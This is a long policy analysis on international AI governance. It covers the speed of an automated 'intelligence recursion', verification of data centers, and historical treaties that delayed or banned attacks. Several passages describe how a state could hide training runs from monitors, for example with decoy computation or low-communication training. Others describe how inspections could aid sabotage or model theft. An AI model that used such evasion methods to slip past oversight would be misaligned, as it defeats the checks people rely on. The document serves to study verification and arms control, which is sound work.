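The 42-day recursion is a guess, and so is the assumption that a rival would notice it halfway through. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years, and they say Abecassis thinks it could take days to weeks. His essay contains no such figure, and reports only that others find it plausible that a recursion would be too fast to respond to. Abecassis also co-wrote the draft treaty, which says that automated AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI "in months or a few years". The two sides are closer on speed than their exchange suggests, and they disagree more about whether months would be enough.

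That depends on when the rival notices and how long the recursion lasts. If the rival notices halfway through, it has time for checking and talks only if the recursion lasts at least 100 days, and if it notices three-quarters of the way through, at least 200 days. A recursion of "months" could be shorter or longer than these limits, while one of years would leave enough time in both cases.

Even when there is time for talks, they could put the worried state at a disadvantage. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, research becomes ten times faster. At that rate, the builder would make 500 days' worth of normal progress during fifty days of checking and talks. The worried state's last chance to act effectively may also come well before the recursion ends, if the systems can already help their owners resist an attack.

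### What AI is already doing in AI research

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, though people still decide what to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. In one recurring test, a model is asked to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

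In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap between a poorly supervised model and a well-trained one each team could close. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

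Estimates of the overall acceleration are smaller. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic's research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the announcement of Mythos Preview, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

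One reason for the difference is that as AI speeds up some of the work, the rest comes to take up most of the time. If people must still do a fifth of the original work at the old pace, the whole process can run at most five times faster, however fast the AI is. To reach the tenfold speed in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, that share would have to fall to a tenth or less. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

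Use of AI in research has kept growing since then. Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Use is a poor measure of research speed, but growth at that rate would quickly make intelligence out of date. If a foreign government took 20 days to check a usage figure, actual use would by then be about 1.6 times as high.

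None of these figures marks the day a recursion begins, so a duty to report automated research would need a measurable trigger, such as the share of experiments that start without human approval. Without one, the builder could honestly report the recursion as late as day 21 because it had only just recognized it.

### What a rival could miss

In a critique of MAIM in AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals would often fail to see decisive progress. They can count chips and data centers, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. His main example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than half the European reporting threshold,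 so a notice system with that threshold would have given no warning of it.

Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts across many laboratories. At least a dozen in the United States are working on frontier models. Spying on them all would be difficult, and it could worsen relations because spies who track a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A state might also spread false information to look less advanced than it is.

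False alarms and missed breakthroughs would both be dangerous. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was pursuing superintelligence, or miss a new model design that put China ahead. A government that suspects a breakthrough must choose between waiting for better information and attacking. Arnold fears that each side would try to attack first because it expected the other to attack out of the same fear. This is Fearon's gunslinger problem, and poor information about the other side would make each side more nervous.

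Recent developments mostly support Arnold on algorithms. OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and GPT-5, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. For 18 months the company's gains came from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Much of that was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149.

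Most research compute is also used outside the training runs that a notice would describe. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for released models accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. A government that received notice of every final run would still know little about where the next advance was coming from.

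Claude Mythos Preview shows how abrupt an advance can be. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes its jump in capability and quotes Anthropic's explanation that the jump came from human research, without significant help from AI. Anthropic kept the details secret, although it told outside reviewers more. A foreign government that saw only the result might have wrongly suspected an intelligence recursion.

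Under the earlier red lines that Hendrycks and Khoja would accept, states would not need to spot the decisive breakthrough itself. This is a good answer for work that requires a large data center. Epoch notes that such a data center's cooling equipment is too big to hide from satellites. In late 2025, it expected companies to keep training at single sites for about two more years. But Anthropic says training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Both can be right, since a satellite can find a building without showing what its chips are doing.

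Denain and Wu also suggest that most spending goes to finding out what works, so a follower that learns the answer can copy the result for a fraction of the cost. Their data on three companies is only weak evidence for this. If it is true, a hidden breakthrough would give its owner a shorter lead, and a rival that discovered it late would have less reason to panic.

### Why a compute threshold ages

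Negotiators would have to keep lowering a threshold fixed in FLOP, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match a given model. Epoch estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. At its central estimate, a developer in about two years will need only 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold. Across Epoch's range, that change could take from 15 months to a little over three years.

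Individual developers can move much faster. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model at predicting text with about 50 times less compute. The run cost about $0.5 million and used roughly half the compute of GPT-3's 2020 training run. It would take about an hour on a cluster that just met the old US reporting threshold.

Even at a single point in time, the model trained with more compute is not always the more capable one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5, the stronger model, had the smaller training run. Epoch expected training runs to grow again, so a compute threshold would still cover many frontier models. A threshold that applied only to pretraining would miss much more. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned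 that laws in several countries assumed pretraining was the main source of new abilities just as companies were turning to other sources.

A laboratory can also get more ability from a model by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it. This takes compute after training ends, so a notice of the training run would not cover it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability this way falls quickly. An ability that only a rich laboratory could afford when the notice went out might therefore be cheap a year later.

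Rules on one stage of training can also push work into another. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on the first stage would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to invent better training methods. If a builder paused a run for a 30-day consultation but kept its researchers and their AI agents working on algorithms, it might resume in a stronger position, and the rival would have lost time by waiting.

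### Notice when construction begins

Notice at the start of construction would come much earlier. Epoch gives about two years for the Abilene site, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports just over one year to about 3.6 years for large projects. But some projects are faster. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after being told it would take two years, and Quartz (2026) says its successor, Colossus 2, was due to reach a gigawatt of power in 12 months.

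Suppose a builder announced a site on the first day of work, finished it in 122 days and immediately began a 100-day run. A rival that learned everything it needed from that notice would have 172 days left after checking and talks. If the build took two years, the rival would have about 780 days.

But the rival would probably have seen the site anyway. Epoch AI tracks construction using low-resolution satellite images taken about every three days, along with permits and sharper images when available. It normally assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is late. An outsider who noticed only the finished roof would have about five months' warning. Construction notices would help most in countries that publish few permits. They would help more everywhere if they included the intended users and purpose, because Epoch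 says outsiders often don't know who is using a finished site's compute.

Early notice is also less informative, because a company can break ground before it knows what it will train there. Quartz counted five gigawatt-scale data centers due to open in 2026, and a rival could not reasonably object to all of them. But while the builder could still change the plans at low cost, the rival could ask for terms such as an inspection room or a limit on linking the site to others.

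Construction notices don't warn a rival of a recursion on chips that are already installed. If a site opened in 2025 and its owner hands research to AI agents in 2027, the rival has known about the building for two years but gets no notice that its use has changed. The parties would do better to treat construction notices as a register of what each site could do, and they could use it to decide how much warning a run there requires. A site that can finish a frontier run in a week should have to give more notice before starting than one that needs three months. The parties could keep the separate duty to report automated research.

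### Whether more time calms leaders

Extra time helps only if leaders use it to find out what is happening or to negotiate, and they could instead use it to prepare a better attack. In October 1962 President Kennedy had six days between learning of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing his response. Most of his advisers at first favored an air strike, but he chose a naval blockade. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, the result would have been quite different and far riskier, though he had an interest in making the process look wise. American forces also used the time to prepare air strikes and an invasion, while Soviet crews got more of the missiles ready to fire.

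Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. Israel had objected through diplomatic channels for years and used part of that time to plan the raid. The time before startup gave diplomacy a chance, but the approaching startup then became a reason to strike, because bombing an operating reactor could have spread radioactive material.

The two earlier numerical examples suggest when preparation is dangerous. In the first, a state could fight a war now, worth 40, or wait and attempt sabotage later, worth 20 + 30p, where p is the chance that the sabotage succeeds. If preparation raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, waiting becomes worth 44 instead of 35, so the state no longer wants a war today but will probably sabotage its rival later.

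In the other example, a state strikes if the probability that the project is dangerous, times a loss of 100, exceeds the loss from striking. If striking would mean a loss of 30, a state that sees a 20 percent chance of danger waits. If it uses the extra time to prepare a quieter attack that reduces that loss to 15, it strikes at the same 20 percent. But if a check that is right nine times in ten finds the project harmless, the state's estimate drops to about 3 percent and it holds back even from the quieter attack. So longer notice without a way to check the project could leave the builder worse off.

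Wargames provide little evidence on this question. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis draws on, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the teams evidently used their time for sabotage as well as deliberation, though he describes the result as stable. He does not say how much warning the teams had or whether any received formal notice.

No published exercise appears to have tested how usable time affects preventive strikes against AI projects. An exercise that compared teams with and without inspection reports could also vary their usable time between 10, 50 and 110 days. Organizers should record the teams' preparations as well as any strikes, because a team that waits 50 days while placing malware in the rival's cooling system has not been reassured. If longer deadlines reduced strikes only among teams that received reports, negotiators should give up some lead time for better access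 to the site.

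## Can declared sites be monitored without making them easier to attack?

A rival that can see inside a data center can judge more quickly whether a training run is dangerous, but it may also learn how to wreck the site or copy the model. Because satellites already show most of what a bomber needs, inspections would add little to the danger of bombing but much more to the danger from hackers, insiders and thieves.

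### Why inspections can prevent a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states reject agreements that could spare them the cost of an arms race because inspectors would also learn things that help a rival in a war or an arms race. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough to explain the refusal, because enough inspectors could catch any cheating. If cheating were the only concern, a state that meant to comply should welcome them.

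In the model, one state might arm and the other might respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal between them requires monitoring that detects cheating often enough to deter it but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. No deal is possible if even the least monitoring that would deter cheating reveals that much.

An example with invented numbers shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose a deal leaves the two states better off by 20 in total, and the monitoring state can offer all of this to the other as a reward for not arming. A secret attempt to arm uses resources worth 2, succeeds 20 percent of the time and is worth 70 if it does. Before counting any lost reward, cheating gains an average of 12 (0.2 × 70 − 2). The cheater loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become obvious, or if inspectors detect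 it first. To deter cheating, the chance of losing the reward must be at least 60 percent (12 ÷ 20). Successful attempts account for 20 percentage points of this, so inspectors have to detect half of the 80 percent of attempts that would otherwise fail unnoticed.

If faster research raised the chance of success to 25 percent, monitoring would have to detect 70 percent. If any monitoring that could detect more than 60 percent would also make an attack attractive, the two states could have agreed on a level between 50 and 60 percent at the slower pace of research, but no level would work at the faster one.

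Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring had no military side effects, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. This is encouraging for AI, but two of their assumptions may not hold there. They assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm, although a commercial training run can look like a bid for dominance. They say a modest rate of false alarms would change little. They also assume that when a state cheats successfully, its new power becomes visible at once, but a government might hide an AI breakthrough. Both problems would increase the monitoring a deal requires.

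### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened if Iraq could have shown that its programs were suspended without making Saddam easier to attack. That is hard to establish, since the United States had other reasons for wanting him gone.

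Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could easily count them in the shipyards. They reached no agreement on aircraft. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so enforcing a limit would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover its shortage of military supplies, the "bareness of the cupboard" in the words of the First Lord of the Admiralty.

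The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this figure doesn't show how much of that spending better monitoring would have prevented. The difficulty of monitoring weapons without making them easier to attack still appears in very different periods. The contrast between ships and aircraft is useful for AI because a data center is as hard to hide as a battleship under construction but easier to repurpose than an aircraft factory.

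### What only an inspector would learn

A rival can already locate a large data center from outside and estimate its cooling and power. Inspectors would also learn which chips work together, what code they run and where the owner keeps saved copies of the model. They might see which software controls the cooling, when the guards change and which engineers are unhappy. These facts would help someone planning covert sabotage.

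A thief would want the model, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the stolen copy would improve the monitoring state's position in the race even if that state never attacked.

They expect inspections to be safer at sites that are owned by civilian companies and hold few other secrets. Civilian companies own many AI data centers, but a cloud company may also serve the armed forces, which was Iran's stated reason for attacking Amazon. Openness matters too. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their open society put them at a disadvantage, so they pressed for inspections while Moscow resisted. American building permits and company announcements may put Washington in a similar position with Beijing today.

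### Seven ways to watch a data center

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must check that declared work is what the builder says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared work, either at known data centers or at hidden ones. The table lists the main methods from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaks | State of development in 2026 |
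|---|---|---|---|
| Site list | Which large sites a state admits to having | Locations, most of them already known | Ready to use |
| Overhead imagery | Construction, cooling and rough capacity | Little that the host could have hidden | In routine use |
| Perimeter and power measurement | Deliveries and total activity | Work schedules, which help a saboteur choose a time | Meters exist; working out the workload from them is unsolved |
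| Network limits | That groups of chips cannot easily join in one large run | Cable layout | Suitable equipment exists; untested between rivals |
| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone has moved or rewired equipment | Floor plan and staff routines | Mature at nuclear sites; unproven in busy data centers |
| On-chip reporting | Which code, data and models the chips used | Potentially all of these, plus a route for remote attack | Basic security features are common; versions rivals could trust are not |
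| Resident inspectors | Whatever the host lets them see | Layout, security and staff, perhaps the model | Long used in arms control; few qualified people for AI |

Power use can indicate whether a site is training a model, as well as how large the site is. Meta's engineers reported that during Llama 3's training, thousands of chips starting or pausing together could change the power draw by tens of megawatts. Demand from ordinary customers usually varies more smoothly. But an owner could disguise a training run by running pointless computations on idle chips.

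Measurement error also leaves room to cheat. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If inspectors can estimate that total only to within 5 percent, the owner could hide about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European reporting threshold and 17 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

Baker and colleagues would therefore combine power sensors with spot checks. The builder would keep records of its training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run on a small, physically secured cluster that both sides trusted. Suppose the records divide the run into 10,000 segments and 5 percent are false. If inspectors repeat 60 segments chosen at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), using only 0.6 percent of the original compute. The sensors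 would show whether the site had done much more computing than the records account for. Researchers still need tests that detect code and data built to fool such checks.

Limiting the network speed between chips would slow down large training runs but still let a company serve customers. Chips that run a finished model can work in small groups, while chips that train one must constantly share their results. For a model with a trillion parameters, each shared update is about 2 terabytes. A connection of 3.2 terabits a second carries that in five seconds, but one limited to a gigabit a second needs more than four hours. At the slower speed, sending 10,000 updates would take five years.

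Restricting civilian activity can make a military limit easier to check, but it also does economic harm. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economy would have lost the value of those vehicles. A network limit is far milder, but it would still prevent ordinary commercial training at the site. Developers could also evade it with training methods that need less communication. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a method that reduced this communication by a factor of 500 in small tests. If that worked at full scale, sending the updates would take under four days instead of five years. Much reinforcement learning consists of running a model many times, which small groups of chips can do. Such groups can also run AI agents that do research. Network limits would therefore be least effective against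 an intelligence recursion, which may be the project a rival fears most.

A more practical problem with seals is that repairs would often break them. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, and most came from hardware faults. Not every fault required someone to open a server, but inspectors who sealed every server would still spend much of their time replacing seals. They could more easily seal the network cabinets and film the loading dock.

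On-chip reporting could reveal the most with the least guesswork, because the chip itself would record what it ran. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes hardware that would alert an international authority if it detected unauthorized code or networking. But Beijing would be very unlikely to accept an American chip designed to report to foreigners. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there, which the company denied installing. If the reporting system could also switch chips off, anyone who broke into it could sabotage the whole site. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

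Another option is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic between chips and compares it with the declared work. Both sides would inspect the device beforehand. Some versions would work with existing chips. But the traffic contains the model's most valuable secrets, so the device would have to analyze it without letting the inspectors see it.

Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new hardware, so governments could start them soonest. Nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose employees were loyal or frightened. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually build several independent layers of monitoring, each able to catch what another missed. But they expect determined states to get around the chip and sensor methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in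 which experts try to defeat a monitoring system before anyone depends on it.

Even perfect instruments would mostly verify facts about computing, such as the size of a run or the score on an agreed test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses compute thresholds as a stand-in for danger because the science of AI safety is too immature to support a better rule. A rival could confirm that a run was as large as declared and still not know what the model would be able to do.

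Negotiators could limit what the instruments reveal to attackers by having them report totals after a delay. A weekly power figure would be much less useful to a saboteur than a live one. But the delay would also leave the rival less time to decide how to respond. In the earlier example, where a rival noticed a recursion with 21 days left, waiting a week for data would use up a third of that time.

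### Who should do the inspecting

The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, limited what inspectors could see. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two countries instead agreed to continuous monitoring at the exit of one missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. The Americans knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations but judged the risk acceptable.

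Inspectors at a data center could also use sensors that reveal only a single fact. Perimeter monitoring would work less well for AI models than for missiles, because a missile has to leave through a gate large enough for a truck. Inspectors at a data center's gate would see new chips arrive, but they would miss a finished model sent out over a fiber-optic cable, mixed in with traffic to customers.

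Argentina and Brazil monitor each other's nuclear sites through ABACC, a joint agency they created in 1991. It sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the same sites. Each country can check whether the other is complying, and each has a reason to treat visiting inspectors well because its own inspectors make the same visits. Brazil has also shown that inspections can work without full access. At its Resende enrichment plant, it put panels around the centrifuges to protect their design, and the IAEA eventually accepted a procedure that tracked the uranium without a full view of the machines. The AI equivalent would be to measure a site's power, chips and data traffic while covering the parts that reveal the owner's methods.

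American and Chinese inspectors would have stronger motives to spy than Argentine and Brazilian inspectors did. Argentina and Brazil were already ending their nuclear rivalry when they set up ABACC, their joint inspection agency, and their presidents had visited each other's once-secret enrichment plants in the 1980s. Joint inspection probably did more to strengthen their trust than to create it.

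In theory, a third party such as the IAEA could monitor sites without making them easier to attack, by telling the rival only whether the builder was complying. Both governments would have to believe that the agency was impartial and that neither side's spies had penetrated it, and Iraq had good reason to suspect that spies had. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants but no routine monitoring of military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap. They argue that visits to the bases might have given the United States targets for a future war, and that a deal with perfect transparency might have been too dangerous for Iran to sign.

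An AI agency would also have trouble finding neutral experts, since most people who understand frontier training work for companies in the two rival countries. It could start with narrower jobs, such as running the trusted cluster for spot checks. Both governments could inspect that equipment, and the agency's staff would not need to enter a data center.

### A list of sites and a promise not to attack them

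India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, although neither has inspectors at the other's. In the early 1980s, press reports suggested that India was considering a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, like Israel's raid on Osirak. The two leaders reached an informal understanding in 1985, and their governments signed an agreement on 31 December 1988. This agreement is the closest precedent for a pact against preventive strikes on AI projects.

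According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, neither country may undertake, encourage or take part in, "directly or indirectly", any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations. The ban covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing facilities, and stores holding significant quantities of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites, but need not describe what happens there. Each side has doubted that the other's list is complete, and the agreement has no procedure for checking. India has proposed extending the ban to civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has refused.

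The lists reveal little, since large nuclear plants are hard to hide. They also give each government some reason to be honest, because an unlisted site has no clear claim to protection. But a government may prefer secrecy to protection for its most sensitive sites, which are the ones its rival most wants to know about.

The agreement faced a severe test when India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Social media users claimed that India had hit the Kirana Hills, which are near Pakistan's Sargodha air base and have long been linked to its nuclear program. Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency* reports that Air Marshal A. K. Bharti denied it. He thanked a journalist for telling him that the hills housed a nuclear installation and said, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there." Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear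 facility in Pakistan* (2025) reports the IAEA's statement that, based on the information it had, no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

India's account changed in August 2026. General Anil Chauhan, who had led the armed forces during the fighting, said India had sent Harop drones to find and destroy radars around Sargodha. These drones circle until they detect a target and then crash into it. According to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026), he said one had found no radar, run low on fuel and come down in the Kirana Hills, about 10 kilometers from Sargodha. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) gives a more cautious version, in which he said a drone may have hit the site. Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility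 at Kirana Hills* (2026) contrasts his remarks with Bharti's and notes that Pakistan had stayed quiet about the matter for more than a year.

If Chauhan is right, India probably did not break the agreement, which bans only actions "aimed at" damaging a site. The public does not know whether the Kirana Hills were on Pakistan's list. If they were, India had the coordinates and still sent drones that could come down nearby, and if they were not, the agreement may not have covered them. In either case, Pakistani officers who saw a drone fall there could not have known that it was out of fuel, and India did not explain until 15 months later. An agreement on data centers should require states to report an accidental hit within hours and ban them from flying such weapons close to listed sites.

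On 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting, the two governments exchanged lists. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts 35 consecutive exchanges, a run that also spans the Kargil war of 1999. There is no public evidence that either side has deliberately attacked a listed site. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and fallout from a damaged reactor could drift across the border, so they would have had strong reasons for restraint even without the agreement.

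Iran had inspectors but no such promise from its enemies. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in June 2025 that the IAEA had been inspecting, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The agency's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked. The presence of inspectors in the country did not prevent the strikes. Bernama's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Says Iran’s Khondab Reactor Site Hit* (2025) reports that one target was an unfinished reactor containing no nuclear material, so the strike caused no radiological effects.

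Bombing a data center, like bombing the unfinished reactor, would spread no fallout, so a promise not to attack would have to work without that deterrent. The Indian-Pakistani wording is broad enough to cover cyber sabotage, and the United States and China could adopt it for commercial data centers that both already regard as harmless. For the most advanced sites, a list and a promise alone would protect the projects a rival feared, so the rival would have little reason to sign unless it could also check what those sites were doing.

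## Would a duty to consult delay a strike?

A consultation clause would require less than India and Pakistan's promise never to attack each other's nuclear sites. A government that objected to a rival's training run would only have to hold off on a strike for a few weeks while the two sides talked. Even that may be too long for a government that thinks its last chance to act is passing. States have signed promises to wait or to talk since 1913, and governments determined to fight have ignored them. A clause for AI would also have to stop the two sides from using the delay to prepare, which hardly any of those promises did.

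### From Bryan's treaties to the 1973 agreement

William Jennings Bryan, US secretary of state from 1913 to 1915, hoped that governments forced to wait would calm down and reconsider. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914) gives the terms he agreed with Britain. The two governments must refer any dispute that diplomacy fails to settle to a five-member commission, and neither may begin hostilities until the commission reports. Each government picks one of its own citizens and one person from a third country, and the two governments choose the fifth member together. The commission has a year to report from the day it declares its investigation open. After the report, both governments may act as they please. Bryan thought this freedom essential because he believed governments would never submit every kind of dispute to a body whose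 verdict bound them.

He also foresaw that a government might spend the year arming. His first five treaties therefore barred both sides from expanding their military or naval programs during the inquiry. A side threatened by a third power could tell the other in confidence, and the freeze then lapsed for both. The Netherlands left the freeze out of the sixth treaty, and almost every later signatory did the same.

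1914-1918-online's *Bryan, William Jennings* reports that thirty countries signed Bryan's inquiry treaties, but Germany and Austria-Hungary did not. After a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania in May 1915, Bryan wanted to offer Germany an inquiry anyway. President Woodrow Wilson refused, and Bryan resigned in June. He argued in his newspaper, The Commoner, that the offer would have eased the tension at once. The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, about ten months after a year-long inquiry would have ended, so a shortage of time to think does not explain that war.

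The treaties have been more useful in disputes that nobody expected to lead to war. In 1989 the United States invoked its treaty with Chile over the 1976 murders in Washington of Orlando Letelier, an exiled Chilean politician, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. According to the United Nations' *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (1992), Chile agreed to compensate the families without admitting liability, and the commission only had to set the amount. It awarded more than $2 million, three years after the American request.

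The League of Nations set a shorter delay. Article 12 of its Covenant, in the amended text published by the UK Foreign Office, required members to take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League Council, and to wait three months after the ruling or report before going to war. In October 1925 the Council reminded Greece and Bulgaria of this obligation after Greek troops had crossed the border. Greece soon withdrew, but it was a small country facing great powers that agreed with one another.

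Italy was harder to restrain. On 26 September 1935 the Council began the formal procedure on Italy's dispute with Ethiopia. *Council's Power*, a newspaper report from Geneva that day, explained that the three-month wait under Article 12 would run from the adoption of a committee's report. Italy invaded on 3 October, before the Council had adopted any report. In the ten months since a border clash, Italy had shipped an army to East Africa, which Article 12 did not prohibit.

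Four days after Italy invaded Ethiopia, the League Council found that Italy had broken its promise. Italy voted against the finding, but *Breach of Covenant* notes that the votes of the disputing states did not count. The wider membership agreed by fifty votes to one, according to *League of Nations Sanctions*, and began work on economic penalties. The penalties left out oil, and Italy had conquered Ethiopia by the following May. Because the League had to negotiate the penalties after the invasion, it lost time and reluctant members had a chance to weaken them.

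The US-Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed in June 1973, sets no waiting period. Article IV obliges the two governments to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a risk of nuclear conflict appears (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974). Each government may keep its allies and the Security Council informed. According to the U.S. State Department, the agreement does not change alliance commitments or the right of self-defense.

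The superpowers faced a risk of nuclear war within four months of signing the agreement, during the Arab-Israeli war. They talked, but Washington also put its forces on alert. Wikipedia's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* reports that Kissinger considered the agreement only "marginally useful". It required talks but did not require either side to pause military moves during them.

All these promises suited disputes that would be no more dangerous after a month's delay. Bryan wanted to give anger time to fade. But a government that fears a rival's AI project may already be calm, and its position may get worse each day the training run continues.

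### Ukraine's requests in February 2022

Unlike the older treaties, the Vienna Document of 2011 gives a worried state the right to an explanation by a deadline. Its confidence-building measures are politically but not legally binding on the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto recommends building on the document for measures that cover armed forces' use of AI.

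Under Chapter III of the document, a state can ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other must reply within 48 hours. A state that finds the reply inadequate can call a meeting, also within 48 hours. After that it can ask for a joint session of the OSCE's two regular decision-making bodies. The document also lets a state invite observers to the area to dispel concerns.

Ukraine went through all three steps as Russian troops gathered around it. On 11 February 2022 it demanded an explanation. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* lists what Russia had to supply, including the activity's purpose, location and end date, and the number and types of units. When the deadline passed, Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba said Russia had "failed to respond", according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's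 military build-up*.

Russia had replied but had given none of the details. The Russian Foreign Ministry said it had told the others that nothing "unusual" was happening near Ukraine's borders, so there were no grounds for using the procedure. It accused Ukraine of trying to distract attention from its own forces. On 14 February it announced that it would not attend any consultations and would oppose any decision taken at them.

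Forty-four states attended the meeting on 15 February, but Russia missed both that meeting and the joint session three days later. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) records the American delegation's estimate at the joint session that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. The delegation asked whether Russia was planning an amphibious landing and recommended that it host a visit with a helicopter flight over the area. The European Union threatened "massive consequences and severe cost" if Russia attacked. Russia invaded on 24 February, thirteen days after Ukraine's first request.

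Russia claimed that the procedure did not apply because its activity was normal. Sweden's delegate pointed out that, under the Vienna Document, the state being questioned does not get to decide whether the concern is justified. If it did, any government could end the procedure by declaring its own activity harmless. An AI clause should state explicitly that an objection is enough to start the talks.

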